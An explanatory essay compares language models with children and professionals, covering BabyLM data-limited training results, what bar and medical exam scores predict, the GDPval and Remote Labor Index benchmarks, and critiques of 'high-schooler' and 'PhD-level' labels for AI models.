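*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper and lower bounds on how many words a child hears. A child surrounded by talk may hear about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five, while a child who grows up with little speech around them may hear 100,000 a month, or 6 million by the same age. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. Frank's totals for a 20-year-old range from 30 million words, without reading, to 400 million.

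Language models train on far more words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that comes to 27 trillion words, which is 450,000 times Frank's upper estimate for a five-year-old, 4.5 million times the lower one, and nearly 70,000 times the figure for a well-read 20-year-old.

Older comparisons give smaller ratios because older models trained on less text. Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, using GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (a trillion). According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 7 million words a year, that comes to 644 billion words, close to the size of GPT-3's training text. At the same 7 million words a year, Qwen3's training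 text would take almost 4 million years.

Frank suggests three reasons why children need so much less language than models. Evolution may have given them some understanding of objects and people before they hear any language. They can also see, hear and touch what words refer to, and they hear much of their language in conversations they take part in. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models complex ones. One way to investigate is to train models on only a human amount of text and test how well they perform.

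### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, is an annual competition to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that these limits come from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech addressed to other people. By age 12 the total is between 24 and 84 million, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. They equate 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life.

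These ages depend heavily on which child sets the rate. The table shows when a child would reach each limit at a constant rate and without reading:

| Words heard per year | Age at 10 million words | Age at 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (Frank's lower bound) | 8 years 4 months | 83 years |
| 2 million (organisers' low figure) | 5 years | 50 years |
| 7 million (organisers' high figure) | 1 year 5 months | 14 years |
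| 12 million (Frank's upper bound) | 10 months | 8 years 4 months |

The same 10 million words could therefore represent a baby in one home and an eight-year-old in another.

The organisers supply a collection of texts meant to resemble what children hear. In 2023 about 56 per cent of it was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles alone made up 31 per cent, and speech directed at children only 5 per cent. Later rounds included more conversation with children, and entrants may now replace the texts with their own if they keep to the word limit.

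The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual adults choose the expected sentence nearly 90 per cent of the time. The competition also includes tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model gets extra training for these tests.

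### Winning methods and scores

These are the BLiMP scores, in per cent, of the winners on accuracy and of the best model that the organisers supplied for comparison in 2023:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, organisers' model, 2023 | 63 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 81 or 71 | 86 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, 2025 | 71 | – |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 | – | 77 |

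All the winners learned at least partly by filling in hidden words from the words on either side, as BERT does. Each layer of ELC-BERT can draw on all earlier layers instead of mainly the one before. GPT-BERT combines the hidden-word task with predicting the next word. AMLM-Hard-Decay more often hides the words it predicts poorly, and Simple Diffusion learns to restore texts with varying amounts hidden. GPT-BERT has two scores for 10 million words because the review that reports them, discussed below, gives 81 in its text and 71 in its table.

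ELC-BERT scored 85 per cent in 2023, a point higher than Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The test suited the small models' vocabulary, because the organisers had removed items containing words that occurred fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection. Even so, ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on these grammatical choices with a tiny fraction of the training text.

The first two rounds set no limit on how many times a model could go through its training text. In 2024, models that made more passes did better, which favoured teams with more computing power. Since 2025, models may process at most 100 million words in the Strict-Small track and a billion in the Strict track, including repeats. For most entrants this means ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, argue that a child may learn from the same sentence more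 than once by remembering it, but that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible.

BLiMP scores were lower that year, but the limit may not be the only cause, because the organisers had also rewritten the evaluation software. When they retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules, its best version averaged 63.0 on the accuracy tests in the Strict track, compared with 58.4 for that year's winner. In the Strict-Small track, the new winner beat GPT-BERT by one point.

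The 2025 round also scored human-likeness. One test measures whether people take longer to read the words that a model rates as less likely. Another uses copies of the model saved during training to estimate when it learned each word, and compares the order with the ages at which children learn the same words. In the Strict-Small track, AMLM-Hard-Decay was the most accurate entrant but scored only 8.4 for human-likeness. MoEP, a model that sends words through different parts of its network, was less accurate but scored 31.5. The two kinds of score rose together in the other tracks, but a high grammar score does not guarantee that a model learns words in a human order.

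*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which keeps the limits on repetition and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. The evaluation tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) again include reading times and the ages at which children learn words. The organisers have scheduled the workshop for late October 2026.

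### Ten times as many words

Much of the scientific interest in these models comes from a dispute about grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with many grammars, so they must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one (the "poverty of the stimulus" argument). Language models have no built-in constraints specific to language, so a model that learned grammar from as many words as a child hears would be evidence against his argument.

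Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon reviewed BabyLM and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (September 2026). They found that models do much of their learning within the first 10 million words, and that going from 10 to 100 million improves them less than might be expected. That increase raised BLiMP scores by 5 points for ELC-BERT and by 9 for GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word. In a series of models trained on Wikipedia and other text, the score rose by 14 points between 1 and 10 million words and by 7 between 10 and 100 million.

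The smaller gain is partly an effect of the scale, since adults score nearly 90 and a rise from 80 to 85 closes about half of the remaining gap. The conclusion also depends on whether GPT-BERT gained 5 points or 15, which is uncertain. The results for individual constructions are more telling. Bazin and colleagues report that models improved little on the constructions they had handled badly after 10 million words. GPT-2 models did about as badly on question formation after 50 million words as after 10 million.

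Question formation is a standard example in the dispute because a simple rule about word order gives the wrong answer. An English speaker turns "The boy who has eaten is sleeping" into a question by moving "is", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The simple rule, which is to move the first auxiliary, would produce "Has the boy who eaten is sleeping?" In one study in the review, researchers trained two small networks on about 10 million words of transcribed conversations with children. One network favoured the auxiliary required by the correct rule in 26 per cent of cases and the other in 15 per cent, so both mostly followed the word-order rule.

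Another test, called MSGS, trains a model on examples that fit two rules and then checks which rule it has learned. For example, a model might be trained to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The rule could be that sentences with an adjective get a 1, or that sentences with the word "the" do. "A big dog barked" would get a 1 under the first rule and a 0 under the second. A test score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule (here, the adjective), and −1 means it always follows the surface pattern (here, the word "the").

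Bazin and colleagues say that most of the 2023 entries scored below zero on MSGS, and that ELC-BERT reached only −0.01 after 10 million words. But the organisers' table gives ELC-BERT 0.29 after 10 million words and 0.47 after 100 million. Llama 2 scored only 0.26 in that table, so a weak preference for grammatical rules isn't limited to models trained on little text. The results on question formation are therefore better evidence of reliance on surface patterns than the MSGS scores are.

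The review also found that making the training text more like a child's experience had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got 61 per cent on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They also scored the same on a similar test limited to words common in speech to children. In a different study, which tested constructions central to the dispute, models trained mainly on transcribed speech beat models trained on Wikipedia.

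Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent pattern as a sign that models and children learn differently, because a model that learned as children do should respond to the kind of language it receives. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because, as they acknowledge, researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Children of the Tsimane people in Bolivia, for example, hear very little of it.

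### Equal word counts and unequal experience

A word count leaves out most of the differences between a child's experience and a model's training, most obviously repetition. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, more than twice what Frank allows for a well-read 20-year-old. In the early rounds, the organisers defended unlimited repetition partly by citing evidence that people replay memories. But replaying some events is different from going through every sentence ten times, and Bazin and colleagues argue that the assumption needs more justification.

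The model also gets its language in an easier form. Transcripts mark where each word begins and ends and spell it the same way each time, whereas a child has to find the words in continuous speech from many voices. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 19 per cent of the words used to train the version of GPT-BERT that won in 2024 were transcribed speech. A model that fills in hidden words can also use the words that come afterwards, which a listener has not yet heard. This seems to help, since GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words, scored 75 on BLiMP after 100 million words, while GPT-BERT scored 86.

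Children also get answers when they speak. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher model's feedback. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model marked them for readability, coherence and creativity. The winner averaged 54.4 on the accuracy tests, well below the 63.0 of the best GPT-BERT model trained on text alone. The word limit doesn't include the vast amount of text on which the teacher was trained, which complicates the comparison with a child.

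Adding pictures has helped even less. No entry in the image track beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for hearing someone say "ball" while they roll one across the floor. These results therefore don't show that sight is of little use in learning language.

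A model trained on one child's own surroundings comes closer. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. The model received still frames with transcripts of speech, and learned to match each frame with the utterance that went with it, without being told which object a word referred to.

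The team tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos. It picked the right frame about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored around chance, so the original model had learned from the connection between what the child saw and heard. The model scored only about 35 per cent on photographs of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds.

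The result covers a small part of language, mainly the names of things that can be seen. The model had transcripts instead of sound, and it could not reach for objects or ask what they were called. It still learned to recognise some objects by name, although the child's recordings contained much less language than even the Strict-Small track allows.

BLiMP's human results come from 20 paid evaluators, who each judged 335 pairs, so they don't show how a young child would do. Bazin and colleagues consider adults a fair standard because studies suggest that children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. That may be fair for the Strict track, but many of the children whom 10 million words are meant to represent are younger than five. A score of 80 per cent after 10 million words could be far above a three-year-old's or somewhat below it. The judgement is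 also easier for the model in one respect, because it only has to rank two sentences, whereas people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct one beside it.

### The argument from sufficient input

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report by one of this year's entrants, notes that the competition does not require a complete simulation of a child. A model can be informative about children's input even if it learns in a completely different way from a child. If a model with no built-in knowledge of grammar learns from 100 million words to make verbs agree with their subjects, the text must contain enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire that skill. This result would disprove the claim that agreement cannot be learned from such text without inborn rules.

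*Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* (2023) proposes using models in this way to find out how much of human language ability can come from experience of language alone. The argument works for one behaviour at a time, and only if the model's input is no richer than the child's. Training on encyclopedia articles, or on the same text repeatedly, therefore weakens it. Vong and colleagues' result meets the requirement about input better than most because the model's data came from an actual child.

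A failure supports a much weaker conclusion. In 2023 the organisers' best model scored 75 on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, and ELC-BERT scored 85 after training on the same collection. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the text lacked the necessary information, when the limitation was in the model. The poor results on question formation could have the same explanation. Bazin and colleagues therefore conclude that current models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, and that the models' failures don't confirm it either.

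Models also allow experiments that researchers cannot run on children, such as randomly assigning learners to grow up with one language or two. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* did the equivalent with GPT-2 models, using matched sets of 100 million words. The bilingual models did about as well as the monolingual ones in one language and also performed strongly in the second. This suggests that bilingual input need not slow a learner down, but only studies of children can show whether it slows children down.

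A language model's success with this input does not show that children learn the same way. Children might reach the same result using inborn constraints, or by watching what people do as they talk. Comparing how the two learn requires other evidence, such as the order in which they learn words or the kinds of mistakes they make along the way. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* reports that limiting GPT-2's design and data did not make its language childlike.

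A good grammar score also doesn't mean that a model has the other abilities of a child who has heard as many words. One study from the 2025 workshop tested whether models recognise breaches of conversational norms, such as giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still well below children. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. When the BabyLM organisers gave models tasks in a prompt, without extra training for each one, the models could not do them reliably. The organisers cite research suggesting that models develop the mechanisms they need to learn from a prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, many times more than any five-year-old has heard.

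## Bar and medical exams: what a pass predicts in people and in models

Comparisons with adults usually name an occupation instead of an age, and the evidence often comes from that occupation's licensing exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the US test for admission to legal practice, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent.

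### Four percentiles for one score

The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish any, as Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out. The nearest match he found was an Illinois chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez therefore compared the same 298 points with other groups:

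| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve. He took its average from published figures and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 per cent score below GPT-4. Removing those who failed leaves 69 per cent of the group. GPT-4 beat 31 of those 69, or 45 per cent. (His abstract says 48, which is the figure his own table gives for a score of 300.)

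Even the last row compares GPT-4 with people who have just qualified, and not with experienced lawyers.

The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. The researchers who ran the exam marked the essays without an official marking scheme and report no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, whose scores are unknown. Independent lawyers who marked blinded samples gave scores at least as high, though presumably also without the official scheme. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th on the essay half of the exam.

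Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 75.7 per cent originally. The score varied with the prompt, from 70.9 per cent with a bare instruction to answer the question to 79.5 per cent with worked examples, or from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers.

The pass itself is hardly in doubt, since 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's lower percentile. But his choice of comparison groups is easier to defend than a group made up mostly of people who had already failed.

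### Why an exam can certify a person

Lawyers rarely answer multiple-choice questions in their work, but licensing authorities can still use an exam because people who have the knowledge it tests also tend to have abilities it doesn't test: judgement about what matters in a case, reliability, and practical skills such as questioning a client.

In people, a bar exam pass can predict abilities that the exam doesn't test. One reason is general ability, since someone who learns legal rules quickly will probably also be quick to understand an unfamiliar dispute. Another is training, because most candidates have spent years at law school, where they practised research, writing and argument while they learned the rules. Candidates also share many ordinary abilities that examiners don't check, such as remembering what a client said last week.

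How much an exam score reveals about practice depends on how closely the two correlate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the correlation among lawyers is 0.5 and that both measures follow a bell curve. Someone at the 90th percentile on the exam is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Their expected position in practice is

0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

standard deviations above the average, which is about the 74th percentile.

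This is only an expectation. About two-thirds of people with that exam score would fall between the 41st and 93rd percentiles in practice, and nearly one in four would be below average. A licensing authority can accept such a loose prediction because its job is to keep out people who don't know enough to practise safely, not to rank lawyers.

If GPT-4 were a person, correcting its percentile from 90 to 62 would lower its expected position in practice from the 74th percentile to the 56th. But the formula can't give an expectation for GPT-4 from either percentile, because the correlation would come from people who had studied law and answered from memory. If a candidate smuggled textbooks into the exam, the answers might all be correct, but the examiners would no longer take them as a sign of legal ability. Martínez similarly says that GPT-4 effectively takes the exam "open-book", because it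 has absorbed so much text in training. The comparison is inexact, since GPT-4 had no book to consult, but in both cases the high score has a different cause from the one that makes an ordinary candidate's score informative.

GPT-4's other results suggest that its abilities don't go together the way people's do. OpenAI put it at about the 99th percentile for verbal reasoning and the 54th for writing on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. It was at or above the 99th percentile in the semifinal of a biology olympiad but below the 5th in competitive programming. Some of this variation comes from the groups it was compared with, because olympiad semifinalists and competitive programmers are unusual people. The two GRE percentiles are easier to compare, since the same candidates normally take both sections.

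Martínez also doubts that the bar exam is a good measure of legal competence in people. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions look little like legal work. Candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass, so a high percentile may mean less than it would on a competitive admissions test. He considers the essays closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4 did worse on those.

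### A medical trial with members of the public

Language models also do well on questions from medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people with symptoms decide what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or went to a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

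When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

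In transcripts of conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when working alone. Users often left out important details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Only a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and the ones users chose were barely more likely to be correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

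An exam question contains the facts that a candidate needs, but a doctor has to get them from the patient. Doctors learn to do this in clinical training, so those who pass the written exam usually have some skill at interviewing. The models had the knowledge but not enough interviewing skill.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. A model's score on a condition was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. Replacing the human participants with a model that played the patient didn't help much to predict people's results either. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did badly on different scenarios from real people.

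The trial has limits as evidence about exams. It included only three models, too few to show whether models with higher exam scores tend to be better assistants. No participants talked to a doctor through the same chat window, so nobody knows how much vague descriptions would have hurt a doctor's performance. The data are from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results with real users. The trial does show that these three models were no more useful than a web search, even though they gave excellent answers to written cases.

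### Judging the work itself

A more direct way to compare models with professionals is to give both the same work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations, including law, nursing and office work such as accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

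On the 220 tasks graded in this way, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better 47.6 per cent of the time. This is close to parity but below it, because ties count as successes and two equally good professionals would each win or tie more than half the time. The judgements were also uncertain, since graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time and could sometimes guess which model they were looking at, for example when Grok named itself. These results are for models from 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GDPval tasks with much newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra.

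In the same month as GDPval, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published a far lower figure in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and gave AI agents the original briefs and files. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would have accepted it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

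| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Single task | Whole freelance project |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Examples of output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, floor plans, animations |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5, less than eight months after the index's launch. Some of the increase may come from a better set-up. Agents now have more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises drafts as a demanding client would.

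The gap between the two benchmarks probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the length of the projects. Within the Remote Labor Index, models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The Remote Labor Index includes much more design, audio and video, where an agent has to operate specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds.

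Different standards for success may also contribute. In a comparison, a flawed piece of work can still win if the alternative is worse, but a client can reject it for a single serious defect. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues changed the prompt. A grader might overlook the squares if the analysis was good, but a client who had paid for a finished brochure probably would not.

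Neither percentage measures how much of a profession's work a model can do. GDPval covers mainly digital occupations, and its tasks come with all the necessary context. The models did worse when the team supplied less context. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes physical work and projects that require direct contact with the client. Both benchmarks therefore leave out the conversations in which a professional finds out what someone needs, which is where the models in the medical trial had trouble.

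Testing a model on samples of legal work requires a smaller inference about its ability to do the job than a bar exam does. A model that drafts a contract to a professional standard has done part of a lawyer's work, though it remains uncertain how well it would draft other contracts or do the rest of the job.

### General factors in people and in models

There is evidence that models that do well on one kind of task, like people who do, tend to do well on others, which would weaken the case against inferring a professional's abilities from a model's exam score. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that a few broad factors explain most of the differences between language models across many benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since reported a similar pattern. OpenAI's exam results also fit this pattern,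 with GPT-4 scoring higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 results listed and lower on only one.

A model that scores higher than another on the bar exam will probably also be better at other things, but this doesn't mean it has the abilities of a person with the same score. A general factor summarises how the members of a population differ. People differ in general ability and schooling, among other things, while models differ in size, training data, computing power used in training, and how recently they were built. A newer, larger model is usually better at most tasks, which is enough to produce a general factor even if models' strengths and weaknesses are nothing like people's.

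A correlation also ignores the average level of each skill. In this invented example, each model's exam results and practical work are ranked against those of the same group of lawyers:

| Model | Exam percentile | Practice percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10th | 2nd |
| Newer | 50th | 5th |
| Newest | 90th | 8th |

Across these three models, exam and practice percentiles correlate perfectly, so anyone who knew the pattern could predict one from the other. Yet the newest model is at the 8th percentile in practice, while a lawyer with the same exam result would be expected to be at the 74th if the correlation among lawyers were 0.5. A skill that every model lacks has even less effect on the factor, because the models don't differ in it.

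To predict a model's practical performance from its exam score, researchers would need both results for a range of models, and the relationship might still not hold for the next generation. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it built an AI judge to replace the people who grade the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human graders' rate of about 3 per cent. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how well the new ones performed.

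One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a mistake can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. An architect usually makes such a picture from a 3D model, so a good picture is a sign that the 3D model is good too. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and a judge had to open the 3D file to find out that the model it delivered was crude and misshapen.

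## From "smart high-schooler" to "PhD-level"

A bar exam result compares a model with one occupation on one test. AI developers also use much broader labels that place each new model at a later stage of education than the one before. The best known come from OpenAI and people who have worked there, and range from toddlers and preschoolers to experts with PhDs.

### The ladder from toddler to PhD

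In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview with Dartmouth Engineering that systems like GPT-3 had perhaps toddler-level intelligence, that GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and that the next couple of years would bring "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that she said a year and a half when asked for a date. Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have 'Ph.D.-level' intelligence*, also quotes her as saying that the systems had reached human level in some tasks but not in many others.

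Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a similar ladder the same month in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. His ladder started one model earlier, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, and he expected models "as smart as PhDs or experts" by 2027.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 "sort of felt" like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Gulf News' *OpenAI's GPT-5 is here* reports that he called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" at the launch event. Neither statement included Murati's restriction to specific tasks. A month earlier, Elon Musk had gone further and called his company's Grok "better than PhD level in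 everything".

| Model | Murati, June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | Preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 | Toddler | Elementary schooler | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| Next generation | PhD for specific tasks | PhD or expert, by 2027 | PhD-level expert in any topic |

Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and Altman compared it to a high school student, a difference of more than ten years. Altman may have had in mind GPT-3.5, the improved version behind the first ChatGPT, which would explain part of the difference. But both were also giving impressions, with no norm group to check them against. Kosinski's age for davinci-002 changed by a year when he based it on different studies of children, but anyone could trace the reason.

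### Converting computing power into school years

Aschenbrenner ties his labels to something measurable, the computing that goes into a model. He counts it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. That is an increase of roughly three and a half to four orders of magnitude in four years. Better algorithms also let developers get the same performance from less computing, and he estimates that they added another one to two orders of magnitude. Together, these gains increased what he calls effective compute by about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

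Aschenbrenner expected a similar increase by the end of 2027, with two or three orders of magnitude coming from larger computers and about two from algorithms. He reasoned that the first 100,000-fold increase had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so the second should produce another jump of the same size. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools and letting them work through problems step by step, which would make a chatbot more like a remote colleague.

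The estimates of computing are reasonable, but converting them into schooling requires two further assumptions, that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of schooling and that the distance from preschool to high school equals the distance from high school to a doctorate. School years don't have a constant size even for children, as the PPVT-III vocabulary scores showed. Thurstone showed that mental age stops making sense at about sixteen, which is where Aschenbrenner's second jump begins. "PhD" is also a different kind of label from "preschooler", because people don't reach a PhD simply by growing older. Universities select a small group and train each of them in one subject.

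*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects more generally that intelligence can be graphed over time only if its levels form a single line from low to high. If they don't, intelligence can't be what is growing exponentially.

Aschenbrenner himself calls comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". His labels describe accomplishments that would have been impressive in a person of that age, but they convey little else. GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, wrote a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes that no preschooler could write, but it was worse at counting than many preschoolers and could barely get to five.

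His forecasts have held up better than his scale. He predicted that models would reach expert level on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two, and OpenAI's o1 beat a group of PhDs on it a few months later. But that prediction followed from trends in computing and test scores, so he could have made it without comparing models to students.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most tasks better than people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) give the definitions:

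1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user over several days.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second. They considered the scale a work in progress.

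Only the second level names a kind of person, and it puts that person at a disadvantage in the comparison with the model. Scientists ordinarily look things up and run calculations. Without tools, someone with a PhD has to work from memory, while a model has absorbed a large part of the literature in training, much as GPT-4 had before it took the bar exam.

Calling these "levels" also implies that they are reached in order, which isn't true of people and is doubtful for machines. Many people who invent things, or work for weeks without supervision, have no doctorate. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports that the model helped to prove a new theorem about prime numbers, which is a good candidate for level four. The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human help with more than half of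 the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours. By that measure, they could not yet work on their own for several days, as level three requires.

### What "smart high-schooler" predicted about GPT-4

Aschenbrenner called GPT-4 a "smart high-schooler" partly because it did better than the vast majority of high-schoolers on exams such as the SAT, so those scores can't also confirm the label. The label is useful only if people can learn something from it about GPT-4 that they couldn't learn from the exams.

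The "smart high-schooler" label was accurate in some respects. GPT-4 could usually write a capable teenager's essay or a short working program, and Aschenbrenner used it every day to write code and revise drafts. In other respects the label understated its abilities, because GPT-4 passed the bar exam and the written questions from medical licensing exams, which high-schoolers don't.

The comparison to a smart high-schooler was also too generous. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) lists things that a competent high-schooler could do and the models of the time could not. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic fell below 10 per cent once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that use no language, the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. Teenagers could also drive cars and serve customers. Models had made up court cases for legal briefs,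 which few teenagers would do.

These examples aren't equally good. GPT-4 had no way to control a car, and most teenagers would also get five-digit multiplications wrong if they had to do them in their heads. The invented court cases are more serious because the label directed attention to the wrong kind of error. Someone who gives work to a bright high-schooler expects gaps in knowledge and checks for them, but doesn't expect fluent, detailed accounts of cases that never happened.

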